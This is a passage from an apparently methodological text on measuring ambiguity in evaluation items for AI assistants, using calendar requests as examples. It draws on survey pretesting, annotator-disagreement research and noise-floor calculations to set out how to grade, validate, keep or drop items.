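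For items like this one, a split ballot is most useful for checking the web probes. If 30 percent of people tick 5 to 11 March but the answers imply that only 10 percent read the question that way, the list of dates may have suggested a reading that people had not used.

### Requests for clarification and slow answers

Coders can also look for signs of trouble while people answer. Conrad and Schober describe an analysis of telephone interviews in which, when their scenario was complicated, people who didn't ask for help said "um" more often, restarted sentences, paused for longer, or described the situation ("I bought a floor lamp") instead of answering yes or no. For a written item, the evaluator could count the questions that people ask back and compare response times for the ambiguous and dated versions.

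Counting requests for clarification misses most problems. Conrad and Schober transcribed a sample of their conversational interviews, covering 165 questions. The interviewers had encouraged people to ask for clarification, but people did so on only 6 questions. On 35, their answers differed from those they gave in the first interview. Some of those changes were ordinary inconsistency, but an evaluator who counted only requests would have concluded that nearly all the questions were clear.

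The number of requests also depends on the instructions and on what people have at stake. In a computer version of the scenario study, people clicked for a definition on 83 percent of complicated scenarios when the instructions told them to use definitions to be sure they had understood, compared with 23 percent when the instructions only mentioned that definitions were available. In another study, people who had to find the rent for a home requested definitions about twice as often as people who answered survey questions based on similar scenarios. The survey respondents had little reason to care about a misunderstanding, which would have led the other group to the wrong rent.

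Response times are hard to interpret for a different reason. Tourangeau and colleagues found that people were slower to judge vignettes near the boundary of "residence" or "disability". A slow answer may therefore indicate vagueness, but it may also mean that the calendar takes a long time to read. A person who sees only one reading may answer quickly even if others read the item differently. In one experiment that Conrad and Schober describe, explanations helped most after very quick or very slow answers. Slow answers and requests can help the evaluator decide which items need more interviews, but they shouldn't affect the label in the key.

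### Marking an item as answer-changing

An evaluator should mark an ambiguity as answer-changing in the key only when enough people read the question in ways that lead to answers that can't both be right for the asker. The evaluator can decide this in four steps.

1. Take the readings that at least two people gave independently, and work out the answer each one leads to with the item's own file and date. For a request such as "Send the agenda to Ana's team", use the list of recipients instead. Ignore people's counting mistakes.
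2. Put readings that lead to compatible answers in one group, and find the share of people outside the largest group.
3. Mark the item as answer-changing if the lower end of the 95 percent margin for that share is above 5 percent. With 100 people, this means at least 12 outside the largest group. Mark it as not answer-changing if there is at most one. For anything in between, ask more people before deciding.
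4. For a sample of the items marked as answer-changing, run a split ballot with new people. If the estimated share differs from the one in step 2 by more than chance would explain, leave the item unmarked until interviews show why.

The 5 percent limit is a judgment call, and the evaluator should set it before collecting responses. Rare readings that could do serious damage still get a separate flag.

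If people interpret the calendar family as predicted, 30 of 100 people would be outside the largest group for the Thursday version and 44 for the version with tentative meetings, so both would be answer-changing. Nobody would be outside the largest group for the Monday version, so the key would list the different readings but mark the item as not answer-changing.

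## Separating ambiguity from other causes of annotator disagreement

Annotators can label an item differently even when they read it the same way, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the item is ambiguous. If it did, evaluators could skip most of the interviewing, because many datasets already contain several people's labels for each item. Some researchers do use disagreement to measure ambiguity. In *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025) score an item's ambiguity as the entropy of its labels. One of their examples is a review that calls a film "surprisingly unconventional and thought-provoking". They suggest that someone who prefers traditional stories might label it negative, but that person may understand the review exactly as everyone else does.

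Disagreement can measure ambiguity only if different readings lead to different labels and people who share a reading nearly always give the same label. The calendar item roughly meets these conditions on Thursday 12 March, but most labelling tasks meet them less well.

### Why labellers disagree

Two people may label the same item differently because they read it differently, but there are other possible causes. They may agree on what the item means and hold different opinions, as with "Does Ana attend too many meetings?" One of them may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a meeting or clicking the wrong button. The item may be difficult, such as counting meetings in a calendar with 40 overlapping entries. Or the labelling instructions may be unclear. If annotators have to mark each request "clear" or "unclear", some will mark "Move Ana's Tuesday meeting to another day" as unclear because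 the new day is missing, and others will mark it clear because they know what it means.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) list careless labels, underspecified instructions and legitimate differences of interpretation as separate ways for a benchmark to fail. Their example of the last is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. This disagreement may come from the vagueness of "sandwich" rather than from ambiguity.

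*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) roughly estimates how much disagreement comes from ambiguity in one task. Workers labelled how two passages were related when no word such as "because" marked the relation. The researchers examined 300 labels, three for each of 100 items. Just over a third matched another worker's label. The researchers attributed 31 percent of the 300, about half of those that matched no other, to inherent ambiguity, and others to missing context or the difficulty of the task. But they inferred these causes from the items and labels, so some of the 31 percent may have had another cause.

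### Why agreement does not prove clarity

A few labellers can agree by chance even when an item is ambiguous. If 70 percent of people hold one reading and 30 percent hold another, three randomly chosen people will all hold the same reading with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37. More than a third of such items would therefore look clear in a dataset with three labels per item. One of the datasets that Alies and colleagues used had an average of 2.8 labels per item.

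Adding labellers doesn't help if they all miss the same reading, as the designers of the census disability question did. Labellers who are similar, or who have all read the same examples in the instructions, may agree because they have all missed the same reading.

Different readings can also lead to the same answer, as they do when the user asks about Ana on Monday 9 March. *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of sentence pairs, asked annotators to explain each label in one sentence, because people can choose the same label for different reasons. But an explanation may justify an answer without revealing how the person read the question, so an evaluator should still ask which days people had in mind.

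### Noise, variation or ambiguity

Much of the research on annotator disagreement uses natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence makes another true (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For years, dataset builders assumed that each sentence pair had one correct label, so they treated disagreement as noise and kept the majority label or discarded the pair.

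Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested that assumption in 2019. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026), disagreement persisted when they added more annotators, and noise around a single true label couldn't account for it. A year later, another team released ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each item. For the pairs it took from two standard datasets, only three of the original five annotators had agreed on a label. In 2022, Barbara Plank named such disagreement "human label variation" and argued that researchers should study it instead of removing it.

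Collecting a hundred labels for an item measures disagreement precisely but doesn't reveal its cause. One ChaosNLI pair has the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the hypothesis "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful." Annotators chose entailment 25 times, neutral 49 times and contradiction 26 times, which is close to the maximum possible disagreement. The same labels could result if annotators disagreed about whether "can be" implies that the offices sometimes aren't helpful, or if they understood the premise in the same way but differed in how strictly they judged what it implies.

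Obvious features of the wording don't identify the cause either. Choi tested whether words that complicate logical inference, such as "not", "every" and "most", explained how much annotators disagreed on 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs. These words explained only a few percent of the variation in the entropy of the annotators' labels. The result may not extend to ordinary pairs, since the pairs in ChaosNLI were selected because people had already disagreed on them.

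Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) argue in *From Disagreement to Understanding* that researchers should identify ambiguity before modeling disagreement. Their proposed system first decides whether a pair is ambiguous, then classifies the ambiguity, rewrites the pair once for each reading, and finally labels each version. They consider ambiguity in the text a more reliable sign of real differences in interpretation than disagreement is, because some disagreements are mistakes and clearer instructions can remove others.

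This order makes sense for an evaluator, who needs to know about readings as well as labels. But Jayaweera and Dorr have not tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that there is no established method for separating ambiguity from the other causes. Their own examples show how hard it is. In one, an organisation "hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people" when a new building opens, and the question is whether it already has a waiting list. They class this as ambiguity, although two people could understand every word in the same way and disagree only about how much to infer. They also follow an earlier classification that attributes disagreement to unclear instructions when annotators can't tell what time a sentence refers to, but in the calendar item that uncertainty is the ambiguity.

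### What AmbiEnt found

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* directly tests whether ambiguity explains disagreement. The researchers built AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs, 35.2 percent of them ambiguous. Each ambiguous pair has two or more correct labels, with a rewording for each label. The researchers wrote or collected 142 pairs themselves, and a language model generated the rest. Two linguistics students independently labelled each of the generated pairs, and one of the researchers combined their work into a final answer.

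Four of the researchers also labelled the same 50 pairs to measure their agreement. Kappa was 0.65 on whether entailment was a possible label, 0.62 for contradiction and 0.44 for neutral. The low agreement on neutral matters because that label often determines whether a pair counts as ambiguous. It is one of the two correct labels in five of the seven ambiguous examples printed in the paper. Even experts who know what they are looking for can therefore disagree about which pairs are ambiguous.

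The researchers then gave ambiguous pairs to crowdworkers, nine for each pair. The workers first chose a single label for the original pair, and later one for each rewording. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.12 for the originals, barely above chance, and 0.67 for the rewordings. The table shows the nine labels for two of the pairs.

| Pair | Original wording | First rewording | Second rewording |
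|---|---|---|---|
| In March, a couple plan to marry "next December". Are they planning it for next year? | 3 entailment, 2 neutral, 4 contradiction | "December next year": 9 entailment | "The coming December": 9 contradiction |
| John and Anna are married. Are they "not a couple"? | 5 neutral, 4 contradiction | "Both married": 7 neutral, 2 entailment | "Married to each other": 9 contradiction |

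"Next December" is much like "last week", and the choice of reading seems to explain all the disagreement about it. In the example with John and Anna, two people still gave a different label after the rewording. Perhaps they thought "both married" implied that John and Anna were not married to each other.

These results are good evidence that different readings can cause most of the disagreement on an item. They don't show how often this happens in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers chose pairs whose readings lead to different labels. The rewordings are also more explicit, which might have made the task easier in other ways. The researchers didn't reword any clear pairs for comparison.

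Between the two labelling steps, the workers saw the possible interpretations and marked the plausible ones. On average, 93.7 percent of them accepted every true reading. Indiscriminate approval can't explain this, because if the workers had accepted true readings only as often as false ones (46.7 percent of the time), they would have approved both of two true readings only about 22 percent of the time. Some of the false alternatives may have been acceptable, since the researchers made them by translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back, which often changed the meaning only slightly.

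The researchers conclude that individuals can recognise several readings. But the experiment gave the workers the readings, so it can't show how many people would notice the ambiguity unprompted or which reading each person thought of first.

### How the labelling task changes the labels

The layout of the task can also lead people to give different labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, all with the same definitions. When both categories were on one screen, people marked 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech and 51.6 percent as offensive. When people checked all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language, they marked 33.5 percent as hate speech. The reverse order gave the highest share of tweets marked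 as offensive, 59.0 percent.

The tweets were the same throughout, so their ambiguity can't explain why these averages differ. If a dataset combines labels from several layouts, some of its disagreement will come from the layouts. An evaluator should use the same screen for every version of an item family. Otherwise, a difference between the Monday and Thursday versions of the calendar item might come from the screen rather than the day of the request.

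Labels from language models vary even more with the design of the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets under 12 designs, three times each. The designs varied in whether the model judged two categories together or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent, depending on the model and the design.

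An item is therefore not necessarily clear because a model gives it the same label three times, or ambiguous because its label changes with the prompt. Reiter and colleagues call variation caused by the choice of model and design "instrument uncertainty", and distinguish it from ambiguity in the item. Testing a layout on people also doesn't show how models will respond to it. Putting the two categories together lowered people's rate of offensive labels by about 6 percentage points but raised the models' rate by almost 3. The study covers only two subjective categories, so the effects may be smaller for questions with a definite answer, such as how many meetings Ana attended.

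### The noise floor

People don't always repeat their answers, even when the layout and their reading of the question stay the same. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) measured this in 53 online surveys by asking a question twice in the same survey, usually with several similar questions in between. Most of the questions asked people to choose between two candidates or policies. On average, 23.0 percent of people changed their answer. They had little reason to change their minds within a few minutes, and apparently few noticed the repetition. In an earlier study with the same design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

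Jenke and King argue that much of this instability comes from how people naturally make decisions, not from poor questions. When they improved the wording of four questions from a national election survey, instability rose slightly for two and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This is evidence that ordinary flaws in wording aren't the cause, but four questions are too few to rule out ambiguity as a cause elsewhere. Someone who reads a question differently the second time would also change their answer.

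To see what a noise floor of this size would do to an answer key, suppose a yes-or-no item has only one reading and each person gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently each time. A person's two answers differ if exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability

2e(1 − e) = 0.23, so e ≈ 0.13.

With 100 people, about 13 would answer this clear item incorrectly. The rule for marking an item as answer-changing requires at least 12 people outside the largest group. An evaluator who applied that rule to people's answers, instead of to the readings they reported, would probably mark the item as ambiguous.

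Now suppose the item really is ambiguous. Ana's only meeting was on Monday 9 March, and on Thursday 12 March the user asks, "Did Ana attend a meeting last week?" The 30 percent who mean the past seven days should say yes, and the 70 percent who mean the previous calendar week should say no. With slips, the share who say yes is

0.30 × 0.87 + 0.70 × 0.13 ≈ 0.35.

With slips, the 30/70 split looks like 35/65, and the divergence over answers rises from 0.42 to 0.457. Divergence rises much more on the clear item, from 0 to 0.23, so slips make clear and ambiguous items look more alike.

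Subtracting the noise floor from 0.457 would leave only 0.23, which is too low, because some slips make people with different readings agree. For two possible answers, the correct adjustment is

(observed divergence − floor) / (1 − 2 × floor) = (0.457 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.42.

The floor for the calendar item is probably well below 23 percent, since people can check the file. In Jenke and King's study, instability was close to zero for a question about gender and 53 percent for a long question with a seven-point scale. About half of the people limited to two seconds changed their answers, compared with 26 percent of those who had six seconds. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), where people chose between patients, only 4 to 7 percent of repeated choices changed, which would mean slip rates of about 2 to 4 percent. Because the floor varies this much, evaluators should measure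 it on their own items instead of using a figure from another study.

### Combining repeats with stated readings

Repeating an item also helps identify the cause of disagreement. The table compares three invented items. The first two are the clear item and the 30/70 item from the calculation above. Everyone reads the third the same way but finds it so hard that each person has a 35 percent chance of saying yes each time.

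| Item | Yes on the first asking | Yes both times | No both times | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, with slips | 13% | 2% | 75% | 23% |
| Two readings (30/70), with slips | 35% | 24% | 53% | 23% |
| One reading, everyone guessing | 35% | 12% | 42% | 46% |

The second and third items look identical if each person answers once. When people answer twice, more of them give the minority answer both times on the second item than on the third, and half as many change their answer. On the third item, one person's two answers differ as often as two different people's answers do, so there is no sign of a lasting difference between people.

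A steady minority could still be due to differences of opinion, or to people who consistently misunderstand the instructions. To rule these out, the evaluator also has to ask people how they interpreted the item. On the 30/70 item, 100 people would divide, on average, as follows.

| Stated reading | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| Past seven days | 26 | 4 |
| Previous calendar week | 9 | 61 |

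Of the 35 people who said yes, 26 gave the answer that followed from their reading of the question and 9 made a slip. Another 4 people slipped by saying no. The evaluator can tell which answers were slips because a person's reading and the calendar together determine the correct answer. If the question asked for an opinion, the evaluator could establish only that people with the same reading disagreed.

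Together, the two kinds of evidence distinguish most of the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | What people say the item means | When the same person answers twice |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings | Their accounts differ, and their answers fit them | Usually the same answer |
| Different opinions | The same thing | Usually the same answer |
| Slips | The same thing | Occasional changes |
| Difficulty | The same thing | Frequent changes, unless people repeat the same mistake |
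| Unclear labelling instructions | The same thing, but they explain the labels differently | Usually the same answer |

Asking people how they read the question may influence their second answer, so it is better to use two groups. One group answers once and then reports the days they had in mind, which gives the shares for the key. The other answers twice, with unrelated items in between, and reports the days only at the end. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would make the noise floor look too low. The calendar item is probably easier to remember than a choice between two invented candidates, so the second round might have to come a few days later. The second group doesn't have to cover every item. With 100 people and a floor of 23 percent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and pooling several similar items would reduce it.

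Ambiguity is harder to detect when someone interprets an item differently the second time they are asked, because their answers will look like guessing. If a noticeable number of people change their answers on an item that is easy to work out, the evaluator should interview some of them before attributing the changes to slips.

*VariErr NLI* used a similar design. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained each label. Two months later, they judged whether all the labels and explanations made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If an annotator rejects their own earlier label, it was probably a mistake, but if they still accept it and others disagree, the difference is more likely to be real.

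*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used these judgments to estimate how much variation came from the items and how much from the people. Whether a judge accepted a label depended about as much on who was judging as on the item, and some pairs of annotators accepted each other's labels more readily than other pairs did. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. That is plausible, but four people are too few to estimate how much people in general vary. The differences may also be in how strict each judge was, or in habits that some of them shared, rather than in how they read the sentences.

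### What latent-class models add

A latent-class model can do this kind of sorting statistically. It assumes that each person or item belongs to one of several unobserved groups, and estimates the groups' sizes and error rates from the pattern of answers. The best-known version for labelled data, which Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has one true label. It estimates those labels and each annotator's reliability together. A later version, GLAD, also estimates each item's difficulty.

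These models are useful for finding careless annotators, but an evaluator of ambiguity shouldn't use them to clean the data. They assume each item has only one true label, so they will treat the answers of the 30 percent who mean the past seven days as errors, and may rate those annotators as unreliable. To find different readings, a model has to sort annotators into groups for each item, with a separate correct answer for each group.

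The model then needs enough answers from each person. If people answer the yes-or-no item once, the only data are the 35 percent who said yes. The model has at least two unknowns, the share of people with each reading and the slip rate, and many combinations fit that number. A 30/70 split with 13 percent slips gives 35 percent, but so does a 35/65 split with no slips, or a single reading on which 35 percent of people slip. If people answer twice, the shares who say yes both times and no both times are enough to estimate both unknowns. If the two groups slip at different rates, there are three unknowns and people have to answer three times.

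Even then, the model would fit almost any results, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether it was right. Feldman (1989), in *Measuring Issue Preferences*, describes a similar problem in research on political opinions. By then, researchers had studied unstable answers for over 20 years without settling between two main explanations, partly because their surveys interviewed people only three times, too few to test how well either explanation fits. A fourth answer to the calendar item would let the evaluator begin to check the model.

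The estimates also depend on assumptions. The evaluator has to choose the number of readings, and each person has to keep the same reading throughout. Among people with the same reading, slips must be independent from one answer to the next. If 13 percent of people made a slip on a clear item, remembered their answer and repeated it every time, the model would estimate that 13 percent of people hold a second reading and that nobody makes slips.

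Such a model is more useful if the evaluator gives it stated readings as well as answers. People sometimes report the wrong dates, just as they sometimes miscount meetings, and the model can estimate both kinds of error instead of treating either report as certain. Stated readings also show why each group answers as it does. With only yes-or-no answers, a model can identify a group of people who consistently say yes, but not whether they mean the past seven days or have misread the date of Ana's meeting.

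## Validating the finished item set

By this stage, the example set has 20 item families with four versions each, and 100 people have reported how they read each version. The evaluator still has to check that the 80 grades measure ambiguity. A grade could instead reflect who answered, how the evaluator asked, or how hard the item is. The pass conditions below are judgment calls, so the evaluator should set them before collecting new responses.

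| Check | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Grades repeat in a fresh sample | At least 72 of the 80 grades change by no more than chance allows |
| Independent methods order the items alike | The correlation reaches 80 percent of the highest value that the methods' own reliability allows |
| Planted order matches observed order | At least 90 percent of the reliable differences within families go in the predicted direction |
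| Length, rare words and difficulty don't explain the grades | At least 80 percent of the planted effect remains after adjusting for them |
| Wording doesn't give the grade away | A text-only baseline picks the more ambiguous version in no more than 60 percent of pairs |
| Higher grades predict more misunderstanding in use | Misunderstandings rise from the lowest third of grades to the middle third, and again to the highest, by more than chance |

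### Repeating the grades

For the first check, 100 new people from the same population respond to each version. New coders apply the same codebook, because the original coders might repeat their own mistakes.

Some grades will change by chance. For an item whose readings split 60/30/10, the reading divergences from two samples of 100 will usually be within about 0.10 of each other. The evaluator can find the limit on chance differences for any item by pooling its 200 responses, randomly dividing them into two groups of 100 many times, and finding the difference between the two grades that 95 percent of the divisions stay within. About 4 of the 80 versions should exceed their limits by chance. If more than 8 do, the recruitment or the coding has probably changed.

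A high correlation between the old and new grades doesn't show that they rank the versions in the same order. If half the versions have grades near 0 and the rest near 0.5, the correlation will be high even if the order within each half changes completely.

Control items tend to look slightly worse in the new sample because the evaluator chose them for their good results in the first. If 2 percent of people interpret an item a second way, there is a 13 percent chance that none of the first 100 will report that interpretation. The evaluator should therefore use the new sample to decide whether an item remains a control.

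### How far pretesting methods agree

A grade can be identical in both samples and still be wrong, for example if a probe suggests the same reading to both. The second check therefore compares different methods. Survey researchers have made many such comparisons and usually found poor agreement between methods.

In 1994, Stanley Presser and Johnny Blair tested one questionnaire with conventional pretests, behaviour coding, cognitive interviews and expert panels, and repeated each method. *Evaluating Survey Questions* (Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau, 2012) summarises the results. Conventional pretests and behaviour coding found the most problems for interviewers, while expert panels and cognitive interviews found the most problems for data analysis. Behaviour coding was the most reliable method but did not show what caused a problem. Different people carried out each method, which may explain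 some of the differences in results.

Rothgeb, Willis and Forsyth (2005), in *Questionnaire Pretesting Methods*, tried to separate the two. Three researchers at each of three organisations, including the US Census Bureau, tested three questionnaires with 83 questions in total. Each researcher used expert review, a question appraisal checklist and cognitive interviews, each on a different questionnaire, so every organisation tested every question with every method.

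On average, 2.93 of the 3 organisations found a problem with a question when they used the checklist, compared with 1.55 for expert review and 1.46 for interviews. The checklist flagged almost every question, so Rothgeb and colleagues could meaningfully correlate only the other two methods, which had a rank correlation of 0.27. With each organisation's three methods combined, the correlations between pairs of organisations ranged from 0.34 to 0.38. Each organisation held only three interviews per questionnaire, which must have lowered the agreement.

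Yan and colleagues added statistical measures to the comparison. They wrote five sets of three questions, each measuring one thing, such as how many books a person had read. Four experts rated all 15 questions, and five interviewers tested each question on 15 people. The researchers then used web surveys of 3,000 and 2,410 people to estimate error rates with latent-class models and to measure validity, defined as how strongly the answers correlated with those to a related question. The table reverses signs where necessary so that a positive number always means agreement.

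| Methods compared | Correlation over 15 questions |
|---|---|
| Cognitive interviews and validity | 0.56 |
| Expert ratings and latent-class error rates | 0.53 |
| Latent-class error rates and validity | −0.20 |
| Expert ratings and validity | −0.33 |
| Expert ratings and cognitive interviews | −0.41 |
| Cognitive interviews and latent-class error rates | −0.57 |

The interviews look best here because their results agree with the validity measure, but that measure is weak. For example, the measure for the questions about books was the correlation between answers and education, and people with little education may read a great deal. All these figures are also imprecise because there were only 15 questions.

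### Different problems or unreliable methods

Researchers have disputed two explanations for the low agreement since that study. In *Discussion*, a reply published alongside it, Madans and Beatty were not surprised by the results, because they thought that methods produce different kinds of insight and that a count of "problems" discards most of what an interview reveals. In their *Rejoinder*, Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau accepted that the methods might not converge, but asked what use a method is if the problems it finds are unrelated to whether people answer accurately and consistently.

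A study of US farm surveys supports Madans and Beatty. Ridolfo and Thompson (2023), in *Conducting Small-Scale Multimethod Questionnaire Evaluation*, held 16 cognitive interviews about a question on grain stored on farms and found that people understood it as intended. They then coded recordings of 60 telephone interviews. Interviewers had made major changes to the wording about half the time. In 20 percent of the interviews from one round and 33 percent from the other, they never mentioned key details such as the date or the requirement that the grain be on the farm. The two findings are compatible because many people on the telephone heard a different question. The calendar item could change in the same way if the testing software removed the date before passing the item to a model.

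There is also evidence that both measures are unreliable. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the three busiest interviewers' results correlated with one another at only 0.14 to 0.33, and the median correlation between experts was 0.36. Even if two measures capture the same thing, the highest correlation to expect between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Averaging over four experts raises their reliability to about 0.69, and averaging over five interviewers who correlate at about 0.25 gives about 0.63, so the highest correlation to expect here is √(0.69 × 0.63) ≈ 0.66. The observed correlation was −0.41, with a 95 percent range of roughly −0.76 to 0.13, so unreliability alone is unlikely to explain it.

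When problems were sorted by type, experts and interviewers agreed closely about which questions were hard to recall an answer to (a correlation of 0.86), but not about which had comprehension problems, the type that includes ambiguity (−0.09). If each method simply found its own kind of problem, they should have agreed within both types, so that idea doesn't fully fit the results either. Saris's *Evaluation Procedures for Survey Questions* compares 13 procedures and gives some support to both sides, noting that the procedures assess different aspects of a question and that those relying on personal judgment may give different results when the judges change.

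The two explanations lead to opposite rules for combining methods in an answer key. If the methods find different problems, an item should count as ambiguous when any of them flags it. If the methods are unreliable, it should count only when several flag it. Suppose three methods each flag 70 percent of ambiguous items and 20 percent of clear ones, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule for labelling an item ambiguous | Ambiguous items found | Clear items mislabelled |
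|---|---|---|
| Any method flags it | 97% | 49% |
| At least two methods flag it | 78% | 10% |
| All three methods flag it | 34% | 1% |

An evaluator can avoid this choice by using each method for a different purpose rather than counting their results as votes. Any expert or interview can propose a reading. The evaluator then sets the grade from the share of 100 people who state each reading, so a reading that only an expert thought of has a share of zero. Finally, the evaluator uses answer tests to check the stated readings.

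For the second check, the evaluator randomly selects 30 ambiguous versions whose readings lead to different answers, and estimates in two ways how many people fall outside each version's largest answer group. The first estimate uses the readings stated by people in the first sample. The second uses a split ballot, which compares the second sample's answers to the original wording with new people's answers to wordings that spell out each reading. If the first estimate has a reliability of 0.9 and the second 0.6, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73, and the observed correlation has to reach 0.59.

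### Checking the planted order

The four versions in a family make six pairs, so 20 families give 120 pairs. The evaluator first sets aside pairs whose grades differ by no more than chance could explain. In at least 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the grades should differ in the direction the writer predicted.

A pair that shows no reliable difference can also reveal that the writer left open a word most people read the same way. If 97 percent of people counted only the meetings Ana had accepted, for example, leaving "attend" open would raise the reading divergence only from 0.54 to 0.57, too little to detect.

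Yan and colleagues had trouble with planted flaws as well. They made one question worse in each of two sets. They changed "their neighbors" to "other people" in a question about whether people nearby are willing to help their neighbors. Only the interviews ranked this question worst, and the evidence was thin, with problems in 6 of 15 interviews compared with 4 of 15 and 3 of 14 for the other two questions. The other damaged question asked about books read "either all or part of the way through". None of the five methods ranked it worst, and the experts gave it the best average rating in its set, so either every method missed the flaw or the change did little harm.

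### Ruling out length, rarity and difficulty

Ambiguous versions may also be shorter than clear ones, use rarer words or require harder counting. The evaluator can measure length in words, word rarity by frequency in a large collection of text, and counting difficulty by how often people's answers fail to match their own stated readings. A regression can then estimate the effect of the planted ambiguity while holding these three constant. If the most ambiguous versions have grades 0.40 higher on average than the clear ones, at least 0.32 of that difference should remain after this adjustment.

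The regression couldn't separate length from ambiguity if every clear version were longer, so it relies on the families in which the ambiguous version is longer.

Even a sound grade may be easy to guess from the question's wording, just as many labels in the older benchmarks could be guessed from the items' sources. To check for this, the evaluator trains a text-only baseline, a simple program that predicts grades from the question's words and length, without the date or the calendar file. The evaluator then tests the program on families it was not trained on. For each pair of versions in a family, the program picks the more ambiguous one, and a tie counts as half right.

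In the calendar family, three versions have exactly the same question, and only the dated version is worded differently. If every family were built this way, a program that had learned "exact dates mean clear" would get the three pairs that include the dated version right and tie on the other three, scoring (3 + 1.5)/6, or 75 percent. If the dated version were the most ambiguous in half the families, the same rule would score 25 percent on those and 50 percent overall.

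The evaluator should run the test again with only the file. In the calendar family, tentative replies appear only in the most ambiguous version, so a model could learn to treat them as a sign of ambiguity. The evaluator can remove this clue by adding a clear question about a file with tentative replies, such as how many invitations Ana has formally accepted. This is better than deleting the items the baseline gets right, because deletion would distort the set in the same way as screening it with a model.

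### Predicting misunderstanding in use

The remaining check is whether the grades predict trouble outside the test. *A Comparison Of Ex-ante, Laboratory, and Field Methods for Evaluating Survey Questions* (Maitland, 2015) used recorded interviews to examine how well pretests predicted trouble with 88 survey questions. The best predictor of how often people asked for clarification combined the problems with meaning found by expert reviews, a checklist and cognitive interviews, and no single method did as well.

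Maitland also used questions from earlier studies that had compared people's answers with records. Expert review alone explained 36 percent of the variation in accuracy, the checklist 10 percent and cognitive interviews 7 percent. Expert review and interviews together explained 41 percent. Yan and colleagues found nearly the reverse, so it is still unclear which method predicts errors best.

Interviewers asked people 53 of the questions again two weeks later. The best predictors of unstable answers included sensitive wording and difficulty with recall, but not problems with meaning. This makes sense because people usually interpret a question the same way both times and so repeat their answer.

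Better pretest results don't guarantee better questions. Yan and colleagues describe a telephone experiment that compared 15 flawed questions with revised versions. Questions that had seemed hard for respondents in pretests also caused them trouble in the field. Interviewers rated respondents as having fewer problems with the revised questions, but the drop in problems that coders heard was not statistically significant.

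Testing for misunderstanding requires people with requests of their own, because pairing up people who have read the items and counting how often they differ would only calculate reading divergence again. Consenting users could ask an assistant about their own calendars and, before seeing its reply, say which dates or people they meant. Asking them afterwards whether the assistant understood them would invite them to agree, as leading probes do.

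The evaluator then matches requests to items with the same phrase in a similar context, and counts how often the most common reading in the key would have been wrong. For "last week" on a Thursday, the expected error rate based on the key is 40 percent. If the observed rate is 10 percent, users probably agree more on the phrase's meaning than the test participants did. With 100 requests for each third of the grades, a rise from 10 to 30 percent would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

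### Keeping, regrading or dropping an item

Some items will give conflicting results even in a set that passes every check. In the table, "divided" means that the number of people who differ is above the limit for a control item.

| Writer's plan | Stated readings | Answer test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Divided | Matches the readings | Keep, with the observed grade |
| Ambiguous | Divided | One answer, because the readings share it | Keep, but mark as not answer-changing |
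| Ambiguous | Divided | Much less divided than the readings predict | Ask new people with an open probe, then regrade; drop if the conflict remains |
| Ambiguous | One reading | One answer | Regrade as clear |
| Clear | Divided | Matches the readings | Regrade as ambiguous |
| Clear | One reading | One answer | Keep as a control |
| Either | One reading | Divided | Interview again; regrade if a second reading appears, otherwise drop |

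The first case is "Send the agenda to Ana's team", which the writer intended to be ambiguous. All 20 interviewees took the team to be the people who report to Ana. But 14 of 100 people in the web sample took it to be the people on her project, and 15 of another 100 selected the project group when choosing recipients from a list. If an interview reveals the interviewee's reading 70 percent of the time, 20 interviews have a 13 percent chance of missing a reading that 14 percent of people hold. The two larger samples agree, so the evaluator keeps the item, with a reading divergence of 0.24.

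The second case is "How many people are on leave today?", asked by someone in the London office. Four people are on leave there and nine in the whole company. When 100 people were given a list of readings, 35 ticked the whole company, which gave the item a grade of 0.46. But only 6 of 100 other people answered "nine" to the question itself, and nearly everyone answered "nine" when the question named the whole company. The evaluator then asks 100 new people an open question about whom they counted, and 7 mention the whole company. The list had probably suggested that reading, so the evaluator uses the open answers instead, and the grade drops to 0.13. The item can't be a control, and the evaluator needs more responses before deciding whether it is answer-changing.

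In the third case, the writer intended the question "How many hours did Ana spend in meetings from Monday 2 March to Sunday 8 March?" to be clear. Everyone reports the same dates and says that an overlapping half hour should count once, but 58 people answer five hours and 42 answer five and a half. When another group answers twice, 47 percent change their answer, about what we would expect if people made mistakes independently each time. In further interviews, people say they overlooked the overlap. The evaluator drops the item because it is difficult rather than ambiguous. Simplifying the calendar would create a new draft, which would need its own test.

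The evaluator should publish how many items they dropped and why, because dropping many would leave a set easier than the requests people actually type.

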